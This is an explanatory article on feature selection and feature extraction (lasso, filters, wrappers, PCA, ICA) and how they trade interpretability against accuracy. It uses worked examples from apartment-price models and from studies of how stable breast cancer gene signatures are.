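# Does reducing a model's inputs make it more interpretable, and what does that cost in accuracy?

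## What does it mean to reduce a model's inputs, and to call a model interpretable?

A machine-learning model is a formula or procedure that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. A model that predicts an apartment's sale price, for example, might use the floor area and the number of bathrooms. Each of these quantities is an input (most of the literature says "feature"), and the number of inputs is the model's number of input dimensions. Some models have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the people who rely on them often cannot follow how a prediction is made. A common remedy is to give the model fewer inputs. Whether that helps depends on what "reduce" and "interpretable" mean, and practitioners use both words loosely.

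### Fitting a model and scoring it

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, worked with apartments sold on the Upper West Side of New York between 2013 and 2015. They had eight inputs for each apartment, from bedrooms to the distance from the nearest school. Their smaller model uses only two. It is a linear model, which means that it multiplies each input by a fixed number (a coefficient) and adds up the results:

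predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet this gives $840,000. The apartment sold for $849,000.

Developers fit the coefficients to one set of cases, the training data, and then score the model on held-back test data. This separation guards against overfitting, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as matching the training data so closely that the model fails on new data. For example, an apartment price model with a separate input for every street address could reproduce every past sale price exactly but be useless for predicting prices at a new address.

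Predicting a number, such as a price, is regression. Predicting a category, such as "defaults" or "repays", is classification. Two scores are common for each:

- Accuracy is the share of cases a classifier gets right. A model that labels 40 of 50 borrowers correctly scores 80%.
- ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier separates the two groups. It equals the chance that a randomly picked defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly picked repayer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.
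- RMSE, or root mean squared error, is a typical size of error in regression, with large misses counting extra. On ten of the apartments, the formula above has an RMSE of about $214,000.
- R squared is the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression model accounts for. For the apartment formula it is 82%.

An R squared of 1.0 is perfect, and a model that predicts the average price for every apartment gets 0. A model can do worse than that and go negative. R squared ranks models in the same order as squared error does, as scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, the manual of a widely used software library, points out. The two classification scores can disagree much more. If 95 of 100 borrowers repay, a model that predicts repayment for everyone has an accuracy of 95% and an AUC of 0.5. Removing inputs could therefore leave accuracy untouched while ruining the model's ability to rank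 borrowers by risk. (Many writers also say "accuracy" for predictive performance of any kind, regression included.)

### Dropping inputs and merging them

There are two ways to reduce a model's inputs. Dropping, which the literature calls feature selection, keeps some of the original inputs unchanged and discards the rest. Merging, or feature extraction, computes a smaller set of new inputs, each from several old ones. *Feature Selection and Feature Extraction in Pattern Analysis* (2019) defines both as operations that turn a case with *d* inputs into a case with *p* inputs, where *p* is no larger than *d*. The *p* inputs are a subset of the original *d* only after dropping. In the simplest kind of merging, each new input is a weighted sum of the old ones. Dropping is the special case in which each sum gives one old input a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0.

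Here are three of the apartments under both treatments. Dropping keeps only the two inputs used in the formula above, while merging produces two scores. Each score is the average of four columns, with every value first converted to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average of ten apartments. Equal weights keep the arithmetic simple. Principal component analysis, the best-known merging method, instead uses the weights that capture as much of the inputs' variance as possible.

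| Input | Apartment A | Apartment B | Apartment C | After dropping | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 1 | 2 | 3 | gone | part of score 1 |
| Bathrooms | 1 | 2 | 2 | kept | part of score 1 |
| Square feet | 750 | 1,300 | 1,990 | kept | part of score 1 |
| Total rooms | 3 | 5 | 6 | gone | part of score 1 |
| Days on the market | 51 | 39 | 213 | gone | part of score 2 |
| Maintenance fee ($) | 947 | 1,110 | 1,280 | gone | part of score 2 |
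| Miles to the subway | 0.179 | 0.110 | 0.183 | gone | part of score 2 |
| Miles to a school | 0.104 | 0.250 | 0.329 | gone | part of score 2 |
| Score 1 | −0.48 | 1.19 | 2.09 | – | new input |
| Score 2 | −0.34 | −0.21 | 1.22 | – | new input |

Either way, the model receives two numbers. If the other six inputs are dropped, a buyer can check the remaining two with a tape measure. If the eight are merged into two scores, nobody can measure the scores directly, and computing them still takes all eight original quantities. Score 1 can be called size, but score 2 has no obvious name. Apartment C's score 2 of 1.22 comes mostly from its 213 days on the market, but a long walk to the subway could have produced the same figure.

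*Feature selection for high dimensional data in astronomy* (2007) describes the same trade-off. Selected inputs keep their physical interpretation, and the others no longer have to be measured. Merged inputs may separate the classes better but lack a clear meaning. *FSinR* (2020), which introduces a software package for selection, recommends dropping inputs rather than merging them where interpretability matters. *Abnormalities and Disease Detection in Gastro-Intestinal Tract Images* (2026) describes merged inputs as uninterpretable without exception, which is too strong, as score 1 suggests. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) report from their work on online courses that the most useful inputs were abstract concepts such as "participation", which sums up how much work a student completes and how the student uses the course materials. Participation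 is also a merged input, but people chose what went into it and named it.

Feature engineering is the broader practice of turning raw data into model inputs. Murel and Kavlakoglu (2024), in *What is feature engineering?*, count both dropping and merging inputs among its techniques. They also warn that many writers use "feature extraction" to mean feature engineering in general, so a reader cannot tell from the term alone whether the number of inputs went down.

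The number of inputs often goes up. One-hot encoding replaces a category with a separate yes-or-no column for each possible value, and in Google's example it helps turn three inputs into nine numbers. Sometimes an extra input supplies information the model lacked. One apartment in the New York data has one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-input formula predicts a price of $1,190,000, but the apartment sold for $649,000. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the error to the model's failure to account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. It adds $350,000 for a second bathroom that a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs. Including that ratio would add an input that a buyer could easily understand.

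### Three senses of "interpretable"

Google describes most linear regression models as highly interpretable, saying that one merely has to look at the weights. Lipton (2016) criticized this kind of blanket claim in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, arguing that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas and that a claim about it means little until its author specifies which one they mean. Three of those ideas concern transparency, or how the model itself works.

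Simulatability is a property of the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the coefficients and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. The two-input apartment formula meets this test, but a linear formula with 400 inputs has too many steps, even though each step is no harder. Lipton therefore denied that any family of models is inherently interpretable. A sufficiently large linear model, or an unwieldy list of rules, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same observation about rules, which can each be simple but too numerous for a reader to follow.

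A model's size can mean the size of the whole model or of the part used for a single prediction. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a branching series of questions, may have thousands of nodes, but each case passes through only a handful of them. A loan officer checking one application needs only that short path, while an auditor reviewing the lending policy needs the whole tree.

A model is decomposable if every input, coefficient and calculation has an intuitive explanation, such as "a bathroom adds $350,000". Each input must therefore mean something on its own, which rules out models that use anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Even plain inputs don't guarantee that the coefficients are easy to interpret. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.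 A milder case occurs in the eight-input apartment model, where the total number of rooms has a negative coefficient because it overlaps with bedrooms and bathrooms, which the model already counts. Someone who reads that coefficient alone will conclude that an extra room makes an apartment cheaper. A coefficient's meaning depends on the model's other inputs, so dropping some inputs can change the meaning of the coefficients that remain.

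Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there is no such general guarantee for deep neural networks. The number of inputs matters less here, although ordinary linear regression has no unique solution when there are more inputs than training cases. Later writers use the term more broadly. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* applies it to the procedure that produces a prediction, so a model that copies the label of the most similar past case counts as transparent.

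Sources disagree about how these senses relate, which matters for merged inputs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, requires a simulatable model to be decomposable as well. By that definition, a model that runs on scores 1 and 2 cannot be simulatable, because score 2 has no readable meaning. Lipton's definitions allow it to be simulatable, since a reader who has the two scores and their coefficients can work out the predicted price on a pocket calculator without knowing what score 2 stands for. Lipton's looser definitions seem more useful because they separate following the arithmetic from understanding what it represents.

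Lipton used the same distinction to argue against the standard preference for linear models over neural networks. A linear model with very many inputs loses simulatability, and one with heavily engineered inputs loses decomposability. Decomposability is hard to preserve because linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the performance of neural networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. Lipton cited earlier work on clinical records in which linear models could approach a neural network's performance only by losing decomposability.

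An input can also be clear to the person who wrote it but confusing to the people who use the model. Zytek and colleagues spent a year with social workers who screen reports of possible child abuse with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. The score came from a linear model with more than 400 inputs. People had written all of the inputs by hand in ordinary language, so the model was decomposable by the usual standards. Yet most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the inputs, rather than from the model or the style of explanation. One input read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The screeners thought others, such as whether the family received food aid, were irrelevant to abuse. A developer debugging the model might have found the same inputs clear enough, so a model can be interpretable to one person and not to another.

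### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

When a model is too complicated for people to read directly, a second method can account for its predictions afterwards. This is called post-hoc explanation, and it leaves the original model unchanged. One widely used type fits a small linear model that imitates the complicated one on cases similar to the one being explained. A lender whose model has 300 inputs could then tell an applicant that two of them, debts and late payments, contributed most to the rejection.

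This also reduces the inputs, but only in the explanation. The underlying model still uses all 300, so its accuracy does not change, which Lipton counted as an advantage of the approach. However, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) stresses that post-hoc explanations are approximations and may not reflect how the model reached its decision, whereas a model that is transparent by design is its own exact explanation. Lipton also warned that anyone who tunes explanations to satisfy an audience may end up with ones that are plausible but misleading.

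### The argument for reduction

People who recommend fewer inputs for the sake of interpretability rarely spell out why it should work. The reasoning needs three premises:

1. A model with fewer inputs is a smaller model.
2. A smaller model is easier to follow.
3. The inputs that went carried little information about the outcome.

If all three hold, reduction buys understanding at almost no cost in accuracy. They can fail separately, though.

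The first premise is true of a linear model after dropping, because each input has one coefficient, which is removed along with it. It isn't true of every model, since a decision tree that uses only bathrooms and square feet can have hundreds of branches. The premise is also harder to defend for merging. A linear model on scores 1 and 2 has two coefficients and a constant, but the scores themselves depend on eight weights, so calculating a price from the raw measurements takes more numbers than the eight-input formula did.

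On the second premise, Lipton described a common claim that sparse linear models, which use few inputs, are more interpretable than dense ones, and placed that claim under simulatability. It has no direct bearing on decomposability, because a short formula with three unintelligible inputs is still unintelligible. *Supervised Classification* (2017) cautiously suggests that dropping inputs can at least help show which of them matter most. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues observed that researchers often assume the number of inputs affects interpretability but rarely test it. They thought the test should be what people can do with a model, such as predict its output or catch its mistakes. Such tests are seldom practical for large benchmarks. Billa and colleagues, who compared sixteen methods on 216 datasets, used the sparsity of linear models and the size of trees as stand-ins for interpretability,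 because human judgements are subjective and hard to collect at that scale. That is a reasonable choice for a benchmark, but it builds the second premise into the measurement, so results of this kind cannot support that premise.

The third premise is about accuracy, and its wording best fits dropping inputs. The equivalent for merging is that the new inputs preserve most of the information in the old ones. *Abnormalities and Disease Detection in Gastro-Intestinal Tract Images* presents merging as losing no information. *Escalation Prediction using Feature Engineering* (2020), a study of customer-support tickets at IBM, is closer to the truth in saying that reduction loses some information but, if done sensibly, also removes noise. A model with less noise to fit has less opportunity to overfit, so its predictions on new cases may even improve.

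The two-input and eight-input apartment models had nearly identical accuracy, so the six extra inputs seem to have added little. However, the comparison doesn't show how much more accurate a model would have been with all eight inputs fitted freely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wanted the two models to be as alike as possible for their experiments, so they reused the small model's constant and its coefficients for bathrooms and square feet in the large model, and fitted only the other six coefficients.

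## How does a method choose which inputs to keep, and would it choose the same ones again?

A computer can instantly try all 28 ways to pick two of the eight apartment inputs. But a tumor sample can come with activity readings for thousands of genes, and no computer can try every possible list of 70. Selection methods therefore take shortcuts, and different shortcuts lead to different lists. Even the same method may return a different list when rerun on slightly different data. This does little harm if the list is used only for prediction, but it matters much more if a doctor or biologist reads the list as an account of what drives the disease.

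### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

*On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) sorts selection methods into the three usual families: filters, wrappers and embedded methods. *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* (Haury, Gestraud and Vert, 2011) compares eight methods on breast cancer data, including good examples from each family.

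A filter scores inputs from the data alone, before anyone trains a model. One of the simplest uses Student's t-test. To find genes that help predict relapse, for example, it takes each gene's average activity in patients who relapsed, subtracts the average in patients who didn't, and divides the difference by its standard error. It then ranks the genes by the size of the result and keeps the top 100. This is fast, but because it scores inputs one at a time, near-copies of a high-scoring input also score high, and the list can fill up with duplicates. The filter can also miss inputs that matter only in combination. If two switches are set independently and at random, and a lamp is lit whenever exactly one of them is on, neither switch is correlated with the light.

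A wrapper trains the model itself on different subsets of the inputs and compares the errors. Eight inputs have 255 non-empty subsets, and the number roughly doubles with each extra input, so wrappers usually search greedily. Forward selection on the apartments would fit eight one-input models, keep the best, and then try each of the other seven inputs beside it. That takes 15 fits, compared with 28 to try every pair, but it can miss the best pair if that pair doesn't contain the best single input. Backward elimination starts with all the inputs and removes the least useful ones in steps. Haury and colleagues started with 12,065 genes, trained a linear classifier, discarded the 20% of genes that contributed least to it, and retrained. About 22 rounds of this reduce the list to 100.

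An embedded method selects inputs in the course of training. The best-known example is the lasso, which dates from 1996.

With any method, developers have to select inputs using only the training data. If data from the test patients influence which genes are chosen, the test score will overstate the model's accuracy. Haury and colleagues avoided this by repeating the whole selection within each of their ten training sets.

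### Why the lasso sets coefficients to exactly zero

Ordinary linear regression picks the coefficients that minimize the mean squared error. The lasso adds a charge for their total size:

mean squared error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β_d|)

Here β₁ to β_d are the coefficients of the *d* inputs, and λ (lambda) is a number that the developer sets. A larger λ leaves fewer inputs in the model.

The lasso is easiest to work through when the inputs are standardized (each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) and uncorrelated with each other, because each coefficient can then be found separately. If ordinary regression would give an input the coefficient *b*, the lasso picks the β that minimizes (β − *b*)² + λ|β|. Suppose *b* is 0.4 and λ is 1. Moving β up from zero reduces the squared error at a rate of 0.8 per unit at first, and more slowly after that, while the penalty rises at a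 constant rate of 1 per unit. Any move away from zero increases the total, so the coefficient stays at exactly zero and the input drops out.

A penalty on the squares of the coefficients, by contrast, shrinks every coefficient without removing any. The square of a number near zero is tiny, so moving a coefficient slightly away from zero adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the improvement in fit always outweighs it.

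Best-subset selection limits the number of inputs directly. It minimizes the mean squared error with at most *k* nonzero coefficients, and it does not shrink those coefficients. The table shows all three approaches on two uncorrelated inputs.

| Coefficient in ordinary regression | Lasso (λ = 1) | Squared penalty (λ = 1) | Best subset (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

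Someone who wants exactly five inputs can specify that number in best-subset selection, but with the lasso they have to adjust λ until five remain. The lasso's coefficients are also smaller than those of ordinary regression, which matters to anyone who interprets them as effects. The lasso is faster, though, because best-subset selection has to find the best of all possible subsets, and there are more than 10¹⁶⁰ ways to choose 70 genes from 5,852. Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026) point out in *SelectArena*, a benchmark of selection methods, that exact solutions are possible for some models and small problems, but most practitioners have to settle for approximations.

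Decision trees have no coefficients, so they need another kind of limit. One option is to cap the depth. A tree three questions deep contains at most seven questions, so it uses at most seven inputs. Another is to add a penalty for every leaf, which is an end point where the tree gives a prediction. If the penalty per leaf equals one percentage point of error, an extra question is worth adding only when it lowers the error rate by more than that. Both limits control the size of the tree rather than the number of inputs, since several questions can use the same input.

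### When two inputs overlap

Suppose two standardized inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, have a correlation of 0.95, and an outcome *y* is exactly their sum. The full model is then *y* = *x₁* + *x₂*.

If we drop *x₂* and refit, the model becomes *y* = 1.95*x₁*, because when *x₁* is one unit higher, on average *x₂* is 0.95 units higher and *y* is therefore 1.95 units higher. The new model still accounts for 97.5% of the variation in *y*.

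Removing *x₂* barely reduces accuracy, but the coefficient on *x₁* now combines the effect of *x₁* with most of the effect of *x₂*. If someone could raise *x₁* by one unit without changing *x₂*, *y* would increase by 1, not 1.95. A reader of the short model would conclude that *x₁* has almost twice its real effect and that *x₂* has none.

The model could just as well have kept *x₂*. In any real sample, one of the two correlates slightly better with *y* by chance, and a method that can keep only one input will keep that one. A slightly different sample may reverse the choice. Keeping both has little advantage under the lasso, since two coefficients of 1 incur a penalty of 2λ and a single coefficient of 1.95 incurs 1.95λ, and a large enough λ leaves only one of them.

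This shows a weakness in the third premise of the argument for reduction, that the discarded inputs carried little information about the outcome. On its own, *x₂* carried as much information as *x₁*. Dropping *x₂* preserves accuracy because it added little to what *x₁* already supplied, but that doesn't justify calling it unimportant.

### Measuring stability

Stability is how similar the selected sets of inputs are when someone repeats the selection on resampled data. Nogueira and colleagues found at least 15 measures of it in the literature, several of which don't correct for chance. For example, if a method picks nine out of ten inputs at random, any two of its sets will share at least eight, so without a correction the method can look stable.

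Their own measure does correct for it. The procedure is to draw *M* resamples of the data, run the selection on each, and record the share of runs, *p*, in which each input made the list. The variance of that input's selection is *p*(1 − *p*) × *M*/(*M* − 1), which is zero if the method always keeps the input or never does. Stability is then

1 − (average variance over all *d* inputs) ÷ [(*k*/*d*) × (1 − *k*/*d*)]

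where *k* is the average number of inputs on the list. The term in square brackets is the variance to expect if the method picked inputs at random. Random selection therefore scores 0 on average, and only identical sets score 1. Nogueira and colleagues call values below 0.40 poor and values above 0.75 excellent, a scale they took over from a statistic for agreement between raters, such as doctors who diagnose the same patients.

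Suppose a method picks two of the eight apartment inputs in each of ten runs. It always keeps square feet, and its other choice is bathrooms in five runs and total rooms in the other five. The average variance is 0.069 and the random level is 0.1875, so the stability is 0.63. That falls in the "intermediate to good" band, even though one of the two chosen inputs is equally likely to be bathrooms or total rooms. The labels seem too favorable for anyone who plans to interpret each input in a short list.

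The measure can also understate a method's stability, because it treats a swap between near-duplicate inputs the same as a swap between unrelated ones. If *x₁* and *x₂* are near-duplicates, a method that keeps one of them by a coin toss scores about 0, although its predictions hardly change from run to run. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem.

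### Gene lists for breast cancer

Schäfer and colleagues found across 71 datasets that selection is least stable when there are few cases for each input. Gene-expression data are an extreme example, with thousands of inputs and often only a hundred or so patients. In the early 2000s several research groups used such data to find signatures, which are lists of genes whose activity in a tumor predicts whether the cancer will spread. The lists predicted fairly well but had few genes in common. One group's list of 456 genes and another's list of 231 shared only 17.

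The groups had studied different patients with different equipment, which could explain some of their disagreement. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed those explanations by using one dataset, with 96 patients and 5,852 genes, and one method, a filter that kept the 70 genes most correlated with survival. When they drew different groups of 77 patients from the 96, two top-70 lists shared 33.7 genes on average. But any two such groups have at least 58 patients in common, so their lists overlap more than lists from separate studies would. Sampling with replacement, to imitate independent groups, cut the average overlap to 12.2 genes, compared with less than one expected by chance. On the Nogueira measure, 12.2 shared genes is a stability of about 0.16.

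Ein-Dor and colleagues then asked whether the top 70 genes predicted better than the ones ranked below them. Using one fixed training set, they built more classifiers from genes ranked 71 to 140, 141 to 210, and so on. Seven of these predicted as well as the top 70, including one built from genes ranked 701 to 770. They tested each classifier on only 19 patients, too few to reveal a small advantage for the top genes. But when they repeated the analysis over 1,000 random splits of the patients, at least one lower-ranked set matched or beat the top 70 in more than 70% of the splits.

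The cause is the same as in the two-input example, but with many more inputs. About 1,234 genes correlated with survival, and the differences between their correlations were small. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, and with 77 patients the random error in each was about 0.1. A gene could therefore move hundreds of places in the ranking depending on which patients were in the sample. Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded that a gene's place on a prognostic list doesn't necessarily reflect its importance in the disease, and that researchers looking for drug targets should search the full list of genes correlated with survival.

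Gene lists overlap more as studies include more patients, but the improvement is slow. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that two breast cancer lists would typically share half their genes only if each study had several thousand patients. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight datasets into one of 1,372 samples. With 600 samples per signature, the average overlap was still only 16.56%. Predictions became consistent with far fewer samples, and with 300, different signatures agreed on up to 94.61% of predicted outcomes. Two signatures would therefore usually give a patient the same prediction, even though a biologist would have different genes to study depending on which one they used.

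Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, compared 47 published signatures with random ones. For each signature, they drew 1,000 random lists of genes of the same length. They then tested how strongly the signatures and the random lists were associated with survival in 295 patients. Twenty-eight of the published signatures (60%) were not significantly better than random lists, and 11 were worse than the median random list. Signatures unrelated to cancer, including one for the effect of laughter after a meal and one for social defeat in mice, were also associated with survival.

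Most of the published signatures predicted survival, but more than 90% of the random lists with over 100 genes were also significant predictors. Venet and colleagues traced this to proliferation, the rate at which a tumor's cells divide. They built an index of proliferation from genes whose activity in normal tissue rises and falls with that of a known marker of cell division. More than half of the genes they measured correlated with the index, and adjusting for it removed almost all of the predictive power of both published and random lists. They compared the situation to the number of television sets per household, which correlates with life expectancy because both increase with national wealth.

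Venet and colleagues scored every list simply, by its first principal component, so a signature with carefully fitted weights might have done better. They repeated the analysis on a second group of patients and with relapse as the outcome, and no more than 40% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones in any version.

Both studies leave open whether a more sophisticated selection method would have found a better and more stable list. Haury and colleagues tested this on four breast cancer datasets of 125 to 286 patients each. They used each method to pick 100 genes, then trained the same classifiers on each list. The table gives the average AUC for the classifier that did best overall, which assigns each patient to the group whose average gene profile is closest to their own.

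| Selection method | Family | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | filter | 0.66 |
| Lasso | embedded | 0.63 |
| Elastic net | embedded | 0.63 |
| Wilcoxon rank-sum test | filter | 0.62 |
| Backward elimination | wrapper | 0.62 |
| 100 random genes | none | 0.62 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | filter | 0.60 |
| Relative entropy | filter | 0.58 |
| Forward selection | wrapper | 0.58 |

None of the methods was significantly better than picking genes at random. However, the datasets were small and the results varied widely, so a real advantage for the t-test could have gone undetected. The gap between chosen and random genes also widened as the number of genes fell, so the success of random 100-gene lists doesn't imply that random five-gene lists would succeed too.

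The filters were clearly more stable than the wrappers and embedded methods. Haury and colleagues were not surprised that the lasso did badly, because it avoids redundant genes, and many genes in these data are redundant. A filter that ranks genes one by one will keep a whole family of similar genes, and will select much of that family again in the next sample. The lasso keeps only one or two genes from the family, which makes its lists short but also unstable, because the genes it keeps can change each time.

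Haury and colleagues also measured biological interpretability by counting how many known biological processes had more genes on a list than chance would explain. The filters scored highest again, although the count was often zero for every method. Two of the filters, relative entropy and Bhattacharyya distance, were more stable than random selection but less accurate. They favored genes with low activity and a few extreme readings, almost regardless of which patients had relapsed. Their lists were therefore probably misleading, even though they were repeatable and had plausible biological interpretations.

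A method can choose the same inputs every time and still choose the wrong ones. *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology* reports perfectly consistent rankings on a breast cancer dataset from a method that picks the genes that vary most between patients. The method doesn't use the survival data, so its consistency can't show that the genes are related to survival.

### Groups, repeated runs and several lists

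Correlated inputs can displace one another from the list, and one remedy is to select them together. The elastic net does this by adding a penalty on squared coefficients to the lasso's penalty. In the two-input example, the squared coefficients sum to 2 when both inputs have a coefficient of 1, and to 3.8 when *x₁* alone has a coefficient of 1.95, so the added penalty favors keeping both. This should make selection more stable, but Haury and colleagues found that the elastic net was not significantly more stable than the lasso on their gene data.

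Researchers can also define the groups in advance. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, recommend methods that keep or drop a whole biological pathway, a set of genes that work together. They describe one such model that predicted tumor volume at least as accurately as alternatives such as random forests (averages of many decision trees) while using far fewer inputs. A biologist can also use a statement that a model relies mainly on two pathways more easily than a list of 70 genes.

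Some evidence suggests that groups of genes are more repeatable than single genes. In *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer*, Shen, Chinnaiyan and Ghosh (2008) compared two signatures that had only two genes in common and found that they shared 142 sets of related genes. However, Haury and colleagues compared the ten most over-represented processes from each list and found them about as unstable as the genes themselves. The two studies used different groupings, which may account for part of the disagreement. Venet and colleagues' results also suggest that much of what the signatures share could be cell division, which would be little evidence for any more specific mechanism.

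Stability selection runs a method on many resamples and keeps the inputs it selects most often. This removes inputs that were selected by chance, but near-duplicates are each selected less often because a run tends to pick only one of them. In the two-input example, *x₁* and *x₂* would each appear in about half of the runs, so a 60% cutoff would discard both, although either one alone accounts for 97.5% of the variation. Haury and colleagues ran a version with 50 resamples that kept the 100 most frequently chosen genes, and found that it was not significantly more stable than the plain lasso.

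The remaining option is to analyze many lists instead of looking for a single one. Ein-Dor and colleagues advised researchers to repeat any arbitrary step, such as the choice of training patients, in many ways and analyze all the results together. (The set of all models nearly as accurate as the best one, known as the Rashomon set, is a broader version of the same idea.) In *Efficient gene expression signature for a breast cancer immuno-subtype*, ten different splits of the data produced ten signatures of 52 to 193 genes, all between 90.1% and 93.5% accurate on validation data. Eleven genes appeared in all ten signatures, far more than expected by chance. A reader can have more confidence in those eleven than in the rest of any one list, though another gene may be missing from the eleven only because a near-duplicate was sometimes chosen instead.

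Reporting several lists of inputs gives up some of the simplicity that made reduction attractive. In the two-input example, it adds little length, because one sentence is enough to explain that either input predicts *y* almost as well as both together, and that anyone who wants to know the effect of each needs the model that contains both.

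## Can a model still be read once its inputs have been merged into components?

A method that drops inputs has to choose which near-duplicates to keep, and the choice is often almost random. Merging avoids this choice by combining the duplicates into a new input. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the best-known merging method as a way to make large datasets easier to interpret while losing as little information as possible. That is a fair claim about datasets, since someone who reduces hundreds of inputs to two can plot every case on one page and look for clusters. But to interpret a predictive model that uses those two new inputs, a person also has to know what they mean.

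### Principal component analysis on two inputs

Principal component analysis (PCA) builds its new inputs, called components, one at a time:

1. Standardize the inputs, as most analysts do, so that the choice of units doesn't matter.
2. Find the weighted sum of the inputs that varies most from case to case. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always produce more variance. This sum is the first component.
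3. Find the weighted sum with the most variance among those that are uncorrelated with the first component, and continue in the same way.
4. Keep the first few components, often enough to reach 90% or 95% of the total variance, and discard the rest.

Suppose *x₁* and *x₂* are students' standardized marks in algebra and geometry, with a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the weighted sum *ax₁* + *bx₂* is *a*² + *b*² + 1.6*ab*. The squares add up to 1, so this equals 1 + 1.6*ab*, which is largest when *a* and *b* are both 0.707. The components are therefore the scaled sum and the scaled difference:

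component 1 = 0.707 × (*x₁* + *x₂*), with a variance of 1.8

component 2 = 0.707 × (*x₁* − *x₂*), with a variance of 0.2

The two marks have a total variance of 2, so component 1 accounts for 90% of it and component 2 for 10%. Both are easy to name. Component 1 is general ability in mathematics, and component 2 is how much better a student is at algebra than at geometry.

PCA does not use the outcome to calculate its components. Merola (2019), in *SIMPCA*, stresses that PCA is not a predictive method, because it is designed only to reproduce the variance of the inputs.

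### Translating the model back

A linear model on components can always be rewritten as a linear model on the original inputs. To find each input's coefficient, we multiply its weight in every component by that component's coefficient and add up the results.

Suppose a physics mark *y* is exactly 3*x₁* + *x₂*. In terms of the components, *y* = 2.83 × component 1 + 1.41 × component 2. Converting back to the original inputs gives coefficients of 2.83 × 0.707 + 1.41 × 0.707 = 3 on algebra and 2.83 × 0.707 − 1.41 × 0.707 = 1 on geometry, which match the original formula.

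If we drop component 2, the model becomes *y* = 2.83 × component 1, or 2*x₁* + 2*x₂*. It still accounts for 97% of the variation in *y*, although dropping a component can remove a model's signal entirely if the outcome depends on the difference between the two marks. But the coefficients have changed from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2, because component 1 gives both marks the same weight. Any model that uses only component 1 must give them equal coefficients, whatever the physics marks are, so a teacher would be wrong to conclude from this model that algebra and geometry matter equally for physics.

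The translation also gets longer with more inputs. A model on two components of 400 inputs has two coefficients and a constant, but translated back into the original inputs it has about 400 coefficients, because ordinary components give nearly every input some weight. The reader has to choose between a short formula in quantities nobody can name and a long one in familiar quantities. The long formula is still useful for checking a specific point, such as whether an applicant's age counts against them. Methods that merge inputs along curves rather than straight lines usually have no such list of coefficients. Wani (2025), in *Comprehensive review of dimensionality reduction algorithms*, rates one of these methods, kernel PCA, as poor for interpretability.

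Naming the components gets harder too. *Does Principal Component Analysis Preserve the Sparsity in Sparse Weak Factor Models?* (2023) quotes the economists Ludvigson and Ng, who warned in 2009 that "any labeling of the factors is imperfect". Their first reason was that every variable in their large dataset had some influence on every component. Their second was that components are uncorrelated by construction, whereas economic concepts such as output and unemployment are naturally correlated, so no component can match one of them exactly.

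### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for components that are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help in guessing another. This is a stricter condition than being uncorrelated. For example, a number picked at random between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its own square but determines it completely. Merritt and Christensen (2023) note in *An Experimental Study of Dimension Reduction Methods on Machine Learning Algorithms* that ICA, unlike PCA, doesn't maximize the variance of each component.

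The classic use of ICA is to separate mixed signals. If two microphones record two people talking at once, each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices, and ICA can usually recover the separate voices. This fails if the signals follow a normal distribution, because then many different mixtures are equally independent. When it works, a listener can name each component by playing it. But few tables of data are mixtures of this kind, and even when they are, each component generally uses every input. A model on independent components is therefore just as long when translated back into the original inputs.

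### Rotated and sparse components

Two components define a plane, and any other pair of axes in that plane fits the data equally well. *Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry* recommends using this freedom to rotate the axes until people can interpret them. Varimax, a popular rotation, favors weights that are either large or close to zero.

If we rotate the two mathematics components by 45 degrees, we get the algebra and geometry marks back. These are readable, but each has half the total variance and their correlation is 0.8 again. Merola lists these as the standard objections to rotation: the components are no longer ordered by variance, and they may be correlated. Rotation doesn't affect the accuracy of a linear regression, because the predictions stay exactly the same as long as the regression keeps the same set of components.

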